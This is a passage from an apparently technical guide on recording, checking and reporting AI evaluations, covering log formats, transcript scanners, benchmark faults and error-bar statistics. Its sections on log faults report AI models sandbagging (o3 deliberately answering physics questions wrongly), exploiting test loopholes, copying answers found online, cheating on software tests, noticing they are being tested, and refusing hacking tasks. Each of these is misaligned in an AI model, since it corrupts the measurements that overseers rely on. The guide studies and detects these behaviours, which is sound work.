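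Operators can also change some settings during a run. Inspect keeps the original values and adds a list of changes, recording who made each one, when and why. A reader who checks only the original values might report a one-hour time limit for trials that had two hours. To avoid this, the reader can use a function that computes the final settings, or check the time, message and token limits stored with each trial.

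If someone later changes a score, Inspect keeps the old value, records who changed it and why, and recalculates the average. If someone marks a trial as invalid, Inspect repeats it the next time it runs that group of evaluations. If the old logs survive, a reader can check whether the evaluator invalidated only failed trials, which would have inflated the score.

When an evaluator retries a failed evaluation directly, Inspect creates a new log file with the same task identifier, which links the two logs. The identifier doesn't link a final run to the tuning experiments before it, and Inspect has no dedicated field for a run's purpose. Evaluators have to record the purpose and the link to earlier experiments in tags or notes.

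By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. These records are enough to check that the temperature setting reached the provider at the start of a run. To investigate a fault that appeared halfway through, the evaluator needs to have turned on full recording before the run.

A second evaluator can extract the settings from a log into a file and start a new run from that file with one command. This avoids copying mistakes, but the file can't reproduce the provider's servers.

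Logs can reach several gigabytes, partly because the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every turn. If an agent takes 100 turns and each adds one message, saving every request in full stores 5,050 messages (1 + 2 + … + 100) instead of 100. Recent versions of Inspect store each repeated message once and compress the file better. UK AISI reports that these two changes together made logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller.

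### What a shared format adds

Inspect's format works well for people who use Inspect, but other frameworks save different fields under different names, and many results exist only as numbers in a paper. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an old model with published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8. The gap came from differences between the evaluation frameworks, which a reader couldn't have known from the scores alone.

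Every Eval Ever is a common format and public database for evaluation results from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers working on how people report evaluations. A record describes who produced the result, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the generation settings, and the scores and what they mean. An optional second file contains the prompts, outputs and score for each item. Conversion programs create these records from Inspect logs and from two other frameworks, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness. By May 2026, the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

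A description of the score prevents some basic mistakes in interpreting it. *Perplexity*, for example, measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Batzner and colleagues report perplexities of 5.47 and 8.79 for Llama-2-7B on the same text, from two different programs. Both programs added up the same prediction errors, but the first divided the total by the number of tokens and the second by the number of words.

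Every run gets a unique identifier, even when its settings match those of an earlier run. This keeps repeated or conflicting results visible, because the database doesn't treat them as duplicates. Contributors can't silently alter an accepted record and have to publish a correction or retraction instead.

To test the format, Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results item by item with HELM's published ones. On one reasoning test, the published outputs of the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the new outputs contained text and scored slightly higher. On another test, the order of the data had changed, so the same instructions selected different items and the scores weren't comparable. On a third, about 92% of the item scores matched, as one would expect from random sampling.

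Item-level records revealed these problems but not always their causes, because the old records lacked details about the servers. The format also requires very few fields, so that contributors can add old and incomplete results. A valid record may therefore contain little more than a model, a benchmark and a score.

Evaluators who keep Inspect logs should retain them after converting to the shared format, which is for comparing results across sources and doesn't hold everything in the original. Evaluators can also send a score to the model's page on Hugging Face, with a link back to the full record, as described in the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*.

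### What an outside evaluator can't record

Many commercial providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. The evaluator can then record how many reasoning tokens the provider charged for, but not their content. This is a serious gap for safety evaluations because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, an agent's intentions often appear in its reasoning before they affect any action. A model that considers cheating and decides against it may leave the same visible transcript as one that never considered it.

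Providers rarely disclose the exact software and numerical format they use to serve a model, and customers can't see which other requests were in the same batch as theirs. An evaluator can at least record the time of every request and run the same small set of items at the start and end of the evaluation. A sharp drop in score between the two runs suggests a fault.

Evaluators can see fewer of the settings when they run a finished agent product. Epoch AI notes that some coding agents on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard set or adjust the model's reasoning effort themselves, in ways that evaluators can't detect or correct. The record for such a run should give the agent's version and state that the reasoning effort is unknown, because entering the default value would be a guess.

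### Should evaluators publish transcripts?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that developers who announce benchmark scores without logs ask the public to trust results without evidence. They want log release to be the default for new models and major benchmarks, with restricted access where necessary. By studying transcripts, they found faults in 25 of 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench already release logs.

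Published transcripts contain the test items and often correct answers. If a developer's software collects them as training data, the next model may score well from memory. Agents with internet access can also find published answers during the test. Copies of Terminal-Bench tasks and solutions are online, so each successful trial needs an extra check. In its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis tells an LLM judge to look for agents that used them.

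The additional harm is small when the items and solutions are already public, as they are for Terminal-Bench, but much larger for a private test, which could lose its value after one careless upload.

Some transcripts contain dangerous information. A successful attack on a simulated network may include steps that work on a real one, and a good answer about a pathogen could help someone misuse it. In these cases, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers leave out the sensitive details, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. Readers then have to trust the third party instead of relying only on the developer's word.

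Confidentiality can restrict evaluators too. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute uses code names and need-to-know groups when it tests unreleased models. It also explains why evaluators may want guarantees that a developer won't log their requests. Running a private test through a company's service sends the test items to that company, so the items aren't fully secret even if the transcripts are never published.

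Storage is the weakest objection to keeping transcripts. If the 1,000 trials in the WebRepair example took up 5 GB and storage cost 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping them would cost 10 cents a month, compared with $840 for the run. Checking the transcripts for passwords, personal data and hazardous content is likely to cost much more, because someone has to read them or verify that a program has caught all such material.

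Evaluators who can't publish full transcripts have several options in between:

| What the evaluator releases | What others can check | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Score of every trial, with coded item names | The average, consistency, and which items differ between runs | The items and answers |
| One example item with its transcript | The format, the prompt and a rough idea of difficulty | All other items |
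| Redacted transcripts | Tool use, errors and limits | Whatever the evaluator removed |
| Full logs for approved auditors | Almost everything, including scoring mistakes | The items and answers, as far as the public is concerned |

Most evaluations should publish at least the score for each item. These scores take up almost no space, reveal little about the questions and let others calculate pass@k or pass^k. Evaluators can name each item with a *hash*, a code that a program calculates from the item's text, so that two evaluators can match items without publishing them. The same text always produces the same code, and recovering a long text from its code is impractical. Short or predictable questions need more protection, because someone could guess the text and check whether the code matches.

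However, item scores can't show why a trial failed. When a safety claim affects a model's release, giving auditors access is worth the extra effort.

### What evaluators disclose in practice

Artificial Analysis publishes unusually detailed rules for its Coding Agent Index, which covers 322 tasks with three attempts at each. The company names the LLM judges, gives the reasoning effort of those that mark the answers, and explains how it treats errors, time limits and refusals. For example, if a provider's safety filter stops an attempt, the company repeats it up to ten times, but a refusal by the model scores zero without a repeat. The tasks in one of the index's three benchmarks remain private.

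The Coding Agent Index went through eight versions between May and November 2026, and several of them replaced a benchmark or changed the scoring, so a score without a version number is ambiguous. The company calculates the published cost from the run's recorded token counts and current measurements of how often the provider discounts repeated input, so this figure may differ from the bill for the run.

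Epoch AI discloses less about the Terminal-Bench scores on its site, which it takes from the benchmark's own leaderboard. It says the scores are generally averages over several repetitions of the whole test, but doesn't say how many. Readers can't tell from this whether two models had the same number of repetitions.

STREAM is the most specific standard for reporting developers' own safety tests. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It applies to benchmarks on chemical and biological risks and has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to the threat, test construction and scoring, elicitation, performance, baselines, and interpretation. The criteria include reporting the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty. They cover only how well a developer reports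 an evaluation, so a poor evaluation could still meet all of them.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's best-reported evaluation met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

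Google's report gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's gave human scores but no confidence intervals. None of the three included an example question or fully described the elicitation. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing one, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested memory or planning.

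A missing detail about the format can change what a result seems to mean. On the virology test, OpenAI asked the models to choose one correct answer and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, which suggests no progress. When the test's makers asked for every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named its format but didn't explain how it might affect the comparison.

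All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so newer ones may be better, but Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed at the time. All three researchers also helped write STREAM. To reduce the risk of one-sided judgements, they had two people assess most evaluations independently and sent the results to the companies for comment.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey, covering about 102,000 published results, mainly from the Every Eval Ever database. It counted each combination of model, benchmark and metric once and checked whether the records included the basic settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. Temperature was missing in 93.9% and maximum output length in 95.6%.

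For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both independent evaluators and developers, the independent evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

These figures probably overstate how much evaluators leave unpublished, because they cover only what reached the database, and a setting in a PDF or a blog post may not have. Moonshot, for example, publishes the temperature and token limits behind its official scores. None of the records for agent evaluations included the limits, although Terminal-Bench publishes its time limits, which suggests a problem with data collection. Some commercial models also don't let users set a temperature. Still, settings scattered across documents are of little use to someone comparing hundreds of results.

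Few results are independently checked. Reuel and colleagues report that 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had a score from only one party. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the threshold is the same for a test with 30 items as for one with 10,000. Readers would need the number of trials and the score for each item to tell which ones are.

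## Checking the logs before trusting a score

Transcripts can show that a low score came from a missing tool, or that a high one came from answers the model found online. Evaluators who look for such faults only after the full run may have to pay for that run twice, so they should first run a small sample and read its transcripts.

### From a pilot to the final run

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to alternate between small debugging runs and larger validation runs until they trust the setup, and only then to start the full run. An early comparison with published scores fits between the two. Each stage can catch different faults:

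| Stage | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on 2 to 5 items | Missing tools, a broken prompt format, logs that don't save | Faults that affect only a few trials |
| Comparison with published scores | A faulty provider or a wrong setting | Faults in the benchmark, which affect the published scores too |
| Validation run of about 100 trials | Occasional crashes, refusals and scoring errors | Rare faults, and faults in items outside the sample |
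| Final run | Faults in particular items, unexpected shortcuts | Anything nobody looks for |

The size of a run determines which faults are likely to appear in it. If a fault affects 5% of trials, a pilot of five trials has only a 23% chance of including an affected trial (1 − 0.95⁵), while a validation run of 100 trials will almost certainly include one. A fault that affects 1% of trials has a 37% chance of not appearing in a run of 100.

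These early runs should use items from the exploratory and tuning sets. The comparison with published scores is worth repeating after the validation run, which covers more items than the pilot.

Even a tiny pilot can show that a setting never took effect. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* tested nine models on 71 hacking tasks, with reasoning set to "high" for every reasoning model, but two of them used hardly any reasoning tokens. UK AISI noticed this when it analysed the finished transcripts, though the token counts from the first few trials would probably have shown it.

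### Seven steps from a low score to its cause

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe how to investigate a suspicious result. Their example uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Ten runs produced 400 trials, each with up to 2.5 million tokens and unlimited submissions. The scores were unexpectedly low.

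1. *Define the purpose.* They wanted to know whether the evaluation had worked as intended.
2. *Prepare a database.* They gathered logs from several models and hacking evaluations, removed empty and incomplete runs, and checked that each model had the same number of trials.
3. *Explore the logs.* In some low-scoring transcripts, the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few such cases, but models refused in many different ways, and some clear refusals contained none of the obvious words.
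4. *Refine the question.* The team narrowed its general question to whether refusals were causing the failures, and listed signs to look for. These included indirect ones, such as an agent that wanders off to work on something else.
5. *Develop a scanner.* A *scanner* is any automated method of finding a pattern in transcripts. This one asked a language model to give each transcript one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) or critical refusal (it never attempts the task).
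6. *Validate the scanner.* A researcher labelled a sample of transcripts by hand, and the team compared the scanner's labels with these.
7. *Use the results.* The team counted refusals for each model. An evaluator could also test the affected items again.

In the second step, an evaluator looking for faults should count the incomplete runs before removing them, because crashes and timeouts show up in those runs.

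The fifth step took several attempts. On the first transcripts, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of labelling the transcript, so the team had to change the scanner's prompt. The team also had it read whole transcripts, because a model may refuse at first and comply later.

Nobody can read every transcript of a large evaluation. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading a sample that includes successes and failures, transcripts of different lengths, items with mixed results across trials, trials that nearly hit a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps.

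Simple counts can also help identify which transcripts to read. When UK AISI plotted the lengths of its 6,390 transcripts, about 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually entered these refusals in the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 trials. Almost a third of its trials therefore did not measure its ability.

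### How far to trust a scanner

Dubois and colleagues report that, in a validation with 400 transcripts, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether a transcript contained a refusal. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, with *recall*, the share of real cases that the scanner flags. With all four labels, 99.0% of the scanner's answers were correct.

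These figures need some qualification. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but credits the scores to Claude Sonnet 4, and it advises evaluators to validate a scanner again whenever they change its model. After seeing the results, the team widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable, then checked the new version against the same hand-labelled transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating a scanner on transcripts that weren't used to refine it, for the same reason that evaluators shouldn't tune a prompt on the items that produce the final score.

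Refusals also seem to have been common in the sample. By the usual formula, an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 transcripts means that the scanner made one mistake and correctly flagged at least 200 refusals. A scanner can do very well on such a sample and still be wrong about most of the transcripts it flags when the problem is rare.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 transcripts have a problem. A scanner catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others.

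| | Has the problem | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are correct, or about 27%. In a validation sample where half of the transcripts had the problem, about 95% of the same scanner's flags would be correct. Evaluators should therefore report the false alarm rate as well as overall accuracy.

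An evaluator who published the share of flagged transcripts would report that 6.7% had the problem, more than three times the true figure. They could correct for the scanner's errors by calculating (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), which gives 2%. But the result is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the evaluator believed that rate to be 4% instead of 5%, the same calculation would give 3.1%.

Reading all 670 flagged transcripts removes the false alarms but doesn't find the 20 missed cases. Even a random sample of 200 unflagged transcripts would most likely contain none of them.

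*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from CAISI (the NIST centre behind the draft guidance on benchmark evaluations), recommends starting with a scanner that flags too much. This is a good approach because a person can discard a false alarm but will probably never see a case the scanner missed. For example, the scanner can flag every use of the internet, and people can then work out which uses broke the rules.

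*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes CAISI's system, in which three models review each transcript. They receive the item's intended solution, the original score, and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and lists the relevant messages so that a person can find them. The system reports cases where the average confidence is at least 5. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable, especially on challenges where the answer can be hidden in many places.

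### Faults that lower scores and faults that raise them

Kirgis and colleagues combine a reading of hundreds of agent logs with cases from other organisations. Many of the faults lower scores:

- *Broken or missing tools.* In several evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. On one hacking test, installing some missing Python packages raised performance by 10%.
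- *Unclear or conflicting instructions.* One benchmark told agents to hold back an answer in some cases, while the scaffold encouraged them to return as much as possible.
- *Scoring errors.* A bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on a set of software tasks by 16%. Overly strict limits on numerical answers understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, by 17%.
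- *Refusals.* These include models that quietly stop working as well as those that decline openly.
- *Deliberate underperformance.* In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some incorrectly.

Other faults raise scores. A model may find the answers online or in files left in the test environment, or it may satisfy the scorer without doing the task. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old transcripts for such cases and found successful shortcuts in at least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, about the same share for SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% for an internal test on known software vulnerabilities.

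These averages are small, but CAISI found the successes concentrated in a few models, so they could still distort a ranking. In the main part of the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

In CAISI's transcripts, models attempted shortcuts far more often than they succeeded. A failed attempt doesn't inflate the score, though it may worry someone who plans to give the model access to real systems. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count each kind of fault separately for successful and failed trials before deciding how much it matters.

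Some faults could raise or lower a score. Dubois and colleagues mention a test of harmful requests in which error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", from which a model could infer that it was being tested. It might then behave more cautiously than usual, or try harder. The International Network asks evaluators to report any transcripts in which a model mentions being tested, and warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

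Using a shortcut, such as copying an existing fix found online, can reasonably count as success if the evaluation measures whether the work gets done and the same fix would be available in real use. A programmer who finds a fix this way has still solved the problem. But many software benchmarks use old bugs whose fixes are now public, and a new bug has no published fix to copy.

### Twenty-five flawed airline tasks

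Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent has to follow company policy while it helps a simulated customer. They used results from 13 models, all run in the same simple scaffold, and started with tasks that almost no model solved or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. They then gave two LLM judges the transcripts of failed trials, the policy and the expected answer, and used them to classify whether the agent or the task was at fault. Finally, they checked all 50 tasks by hand.

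Twenty-five of the airline tasks had faults. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the scoring. Removing these tasks raised the models' average pass^5, the share of tasks solved in all five trials, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Half of the tasks were flawed, so these averages imply that the models' pass^5 on the flawed tasks was about 1.6%. The original figure therefore came almost entirely from the other 25 tasks, which made it a badly misleading measure of how reliably agents serve customers.

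However, the search was designed to find only faults that lower scores. The judges had instructions to skip any trial that had counted as a success, so they couldn't find tasks where the scorer accepted a wrong answer. The figure for a fully repaired test could therefore be lower than 40%.

The judges would also have made poor replacements for the manual check. Compared with the researchers' own verdicts, they did as follows:

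| Judge | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

An evaluator who relied only on GPT-5 would have thrown out 12 sound tasks and kept 2 flawed ones. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other, on 9 of the 50 tasks. A separate manual review by Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on the researchers' list.

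These results give some support to another objection, that using models to check evaluations merely adds a second evaluation with the same weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing a task of thousands of steps. The high recall supports their reply, provided that people make the final decision. Here the judges narrowed 50 tasks to about 35, which only modestly reduces the number people have to review. The reduction would be much larger in a benchmark where only a few tasks are faulty.

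The transcripts also showed a difference between two models that no corrected score would show. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

### The same checks for every model

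An evaluator is more likely to investigate a surprising score than an expected one, which can bias a comparison even if every correction is valid. Suppose two models both score 54%, including 4 points from shortcuts. If the evaluator checks only the newer model's transcripts, its score drops to 50% and it appears 4 points worse than the other model, even though the two are equally good.

Running one scanner on every model doesn't always solve this, because the scanner may work better on some models than on others. Suppose each of two models solves 40 of 100 items, fails 40 and refuses 20, and the evaluator wants to exclude refusals to measure ability. Model A always refuses with the same polite sentence, and the scanner catches 18 of its 20 refusals. Model B tends to drift off the task, and the scanner catches only 10 of its refusals.

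| | Refusals excluded | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 | 40 / 82 | 48.8% |
| Model B | 10 | 40 / 90 | 44.4% |
| Either model, with a perfect scanner | 20 | 40 / 80 | 50.0% |

The 4.4-point gap comes entirely from the scanner. To detect this, evaluators need enough hand-labelled transcripts from each model to compare the scanner's error rates across models. Ideally, the labellers should not know what the scanner decided or what result the researcher expects. Hiding the model's name would also help.

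Hidden reasoning causes a similar problem. If one provider returns its model's full reasoning and another returns none, a scanner will find more signs of cheating or refusal in the first model's transcripts, even if both models behave alike. For a fair comparison, the scanner should read only the parts available for every model. The evaluator can study the extra reasoning separately.

The rules also need to be the same for every model and stated clearly in the prompt. CAISI found that some of its own prompts left out rules it meant to enforce, while others banned research that a human expert would consider normal. If a prompt states a rule that nobody enforces, models that ignore it gain an advantage over those that follow it.

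### When to publish two scores

Suppose a model succeeds in 300 of 500 trials, and a review finds that 20 of the successes came from shortcuts. The evaluator could report any of these scores:

| Treatment of the 20 trials | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as successes | 300 / 500 | 60.0% |
| Count them as failures | 280 / 500 | 56.0% |
| Exclude them | 280 / 480 | 58.3% |

Counting trials in which the model exploited a loophole as failures enforces the rules but may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of these items honestly. Excluding them means assuming that it would have solved them about as often as the rest. CAISI suggests discarding such trials when they are rare and having the scorer automatically count them as failures when they are common. Closing the loophole and testing every model again would settle the question, but it requires another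 run.

The choice can matter far more than this. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated in the same scaffold. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR's standard method counts the flagged trials as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes pushes the estimate beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* puts the highest estimate at over 270 hours and reports that METR regards none of the values as a reliable measure of the model's ability, an uncertainty that a single published figure would have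 hidden.

Evaluators should publish both the original and the corrected score whenever the correction depends on judgement, changes a ranking, or affects a benchmark that others have used. With τ-bench, for example, readers need the original score to compare a new model with older published results, and the corrected score to judge how well the model follows airline policy. The report should also list the affected items or trials, so readers who disagree with a correction can recalculate the score.

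Reporting one score is enough if the evaluator found the fault in a pilot or validation run, fixed it, and then ran the whole evaluation. The faulty results belong in the log as debugging runs.

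## Error bars, number of trials and comparisons between models

A score depends partly on luck even after an evaluator has corrected every fault in the logs. How much luck matters depends on whether readers want to know how well the model does on these exact items or how well it would do on the wider population of similar items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. The mean score is a reasonable estimate of both, but their error bars can differ by a factor of two or more.

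People usually care about an ability, such as repairing websites, and the 100 faults in a test are only a sample of that work. Sometimes only the exact items matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the examples of a driving test with published questions and a set of important open problems.

"Similar items" is an idealisation, because few benchmark authors draw their items at random from a larger pool. For *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) took the 100 newest free problems from the programming site LeetCode, and they acknowledge that these aren't a random sample of anything. Treating the items as a sample is still more realistic than ignoring how they were chosen, because another author would have chosen different items and got a different score.

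### Two sources of variance

Suppose the model solves item i with probability pᵢ in each trial. After K trials, the item's average is pᵢ plus some luck, and the luck has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K. If the items are a random sample, pᵢ also varies from item to item. The two variances add up, and averaging over n independent items divides the total by n:

variance of the score = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n

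The between-item variance is the variance of pᵢ across items, and the within-item variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. If the estimate is only for the exact items in the test, each pᵢ is a fixed number, so the between-item term drops out.

Take 100 items, half of which the model solves with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3. Its expected score is 60%. Every item is 0.3 away from that average, so the between-item variance is 0.3², or 0.09. The within-item variance is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 2, or 0.15. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

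| Trials per item | Similar items | Exact items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 3.0 | 0 |

More trials can't reduce the standard error for similar items below 3.0 points. Another sample of 100 items could easily contain 45 or 55 of the easier items instead of 50, and that alone would move the score by 3 points.

A *95% confidence interval* extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. With five trials per item, a score of 60% has an interval of 53.2% to 66.8% for performance on similar items, and 56.6% to 63.4% for performance on the exact items tested.

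A common mistake is to treat the 500 trials as 500 independent items. The standard error is then √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 points, which is too small for conclusions about similar items and too large for conclusions about these exact items. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake with 16 models, 99 of the LeetCode problems and five runs. In the median case, the interval was about half the correct width for similar problems and about twice the correct width for the exact ones.

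Evaluators don't know the true probabilities, but they can estimate both variances from the score of every trial. If p̂ is the observed success rate on an item, they estimate the within-item variance as the average of p̂(1 − p̂) × K / (K − 1) across items. For the between-item variance, they take the variance of p̂ across items and subtract the within-item variance divided by K. Both estimates require at least two trials per item. With one trial per item, evaluators can still calculate the 4.9 points for similar items, but not the 3.9 for the exact ones.

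Evaluators often estimate run-to-run variance from the total scores of a few runs, which is much less accurate than estimating it from the item scores. In Wang's simulation of 100 items with five trials each, estimates from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the item scores, so their typical error was about 22 times as large.

### More trials or more items

For the exact items, the only way to reduce the standard error is to run more trials. For similar items, new items help more than repeated trials if both cost the same. Here are three ways to use 500 trials in the example above:

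| Items | Trials per item | Standard error for similar items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 3.5 points |
| 250 | 2 | 2.6 points |
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points |

New items are rarely free, however, because someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of trials per item:

K = √((within-item variance / between-item variance) × (cost of a new item / cost of a trial))

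In the example, the variance ratio is 0.15 / 0.09, or 1.67. If writing an item costs as much as running 15 trials, the best number of trials per item is √(1.67 × 15), or 5. If some existing items are still unused, it is better to run each of them once before repeating any item.

Repeated trials help little when a model's result on each item rarely changes. On the LeetCode problems, the models got the same result in all five runs about 80% of the time. Even unlimited trials would have narrowed the interval for similar problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, compared with 39% in the example above. The models ran at a low temperature of 0.3 and wrote a single answer, so agents at higher temperatures may gain more from repetition.

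Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, suggests adding trials per item until the within-item variance divided by K, the number of trials, is much smaller than the between-item variance. With five trials, the first is 0.03 and the second is 0.09, so five trials already give most of the reduction in variance that more trials can provide.

Repeating a few trials can also show how precise a score is, even if the score hardly changes. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five results for each task always agree, one run per task gives exactly the right average, but the evaluator can't tell from single runs that the results agree. The paper proposes running every task once and a random quarter of the tasks twice, then using the number of disagreements to set the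 width of the interval. In tests on recorded results from 16 model configurations, this gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of them than choosing the same number of trials (1,100) at random from all the planned runs. The median reduction was 31%.

Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce variance. In the example, suppose that at temperature zero the model always solved the items it used to solve 90% of the time and never solved the others. The within-item variance would disappear, but the between-item variance would rise from 0.09 to 0.25. The standard error for similar items would be 5.0 points however many trials the evaluator ran, and the score would fall from 60% to 50%. If the model answers multiple-choice questions in a single token, an evaluator can instead use the probability the model assigns to the correct letter as the score, which removes the within-item variance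 without changing the temperature.

### Items that belong together

The formula assumes independent items, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong, so these questions provide less information than ten questions about ten different passages.

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors* for such tests. The evaluator subtracts the mean score from each item's score, adds up these deviations within each group, squares the group totals, and adds up the squares. The evaluator then takes the square root of that sum and divides it by the number of items to get the standard error. If a model tends to succeed or fail on the items in a group together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows.

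Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | What forms a group | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | One problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

If every group has m items and scores on any two items in a group have correlation ρ, grouping multiplies the variance of the mean score by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five items per group and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples, so 100 items give about as much precision as 33 independent ones.

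Repeated trials on one item also form a group, so pooling them understates the variance. In the example, the correlation between two trials on the same item is 0.09 / 0.24, or 0.375. With five trials per item, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.375, or 2.5, times the pooled estimate. Multiplying the mistaken 2.2 points by √2.5 gives the correct 3.5.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which fills templates to produce many versions of each school mathematics problem. Every test had 100 problems, but the number of templates varied:

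| Templates | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score | Intervals that allowed for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, an ordinary 95% interval missed the true value about half the time. An interval that accounted for the grouping by template missed much less often, but still more than 5% of the time, because ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ.

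The 500 items of SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, but grouping matters less here. In the typical submission, the project accounted for about 3% of the variance in results. Scores on random samples of 40 items had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 when each sample had 20 items from each of two projects.

When a test has very few groups, evaluators can estimate the effect from older results. Qiu used ten public SWE-bench submissions to predict how much the spread would grow for 119 others. For samples from at least two projects, the predictions were within 3% of the median increase, though individual submissions varied more.

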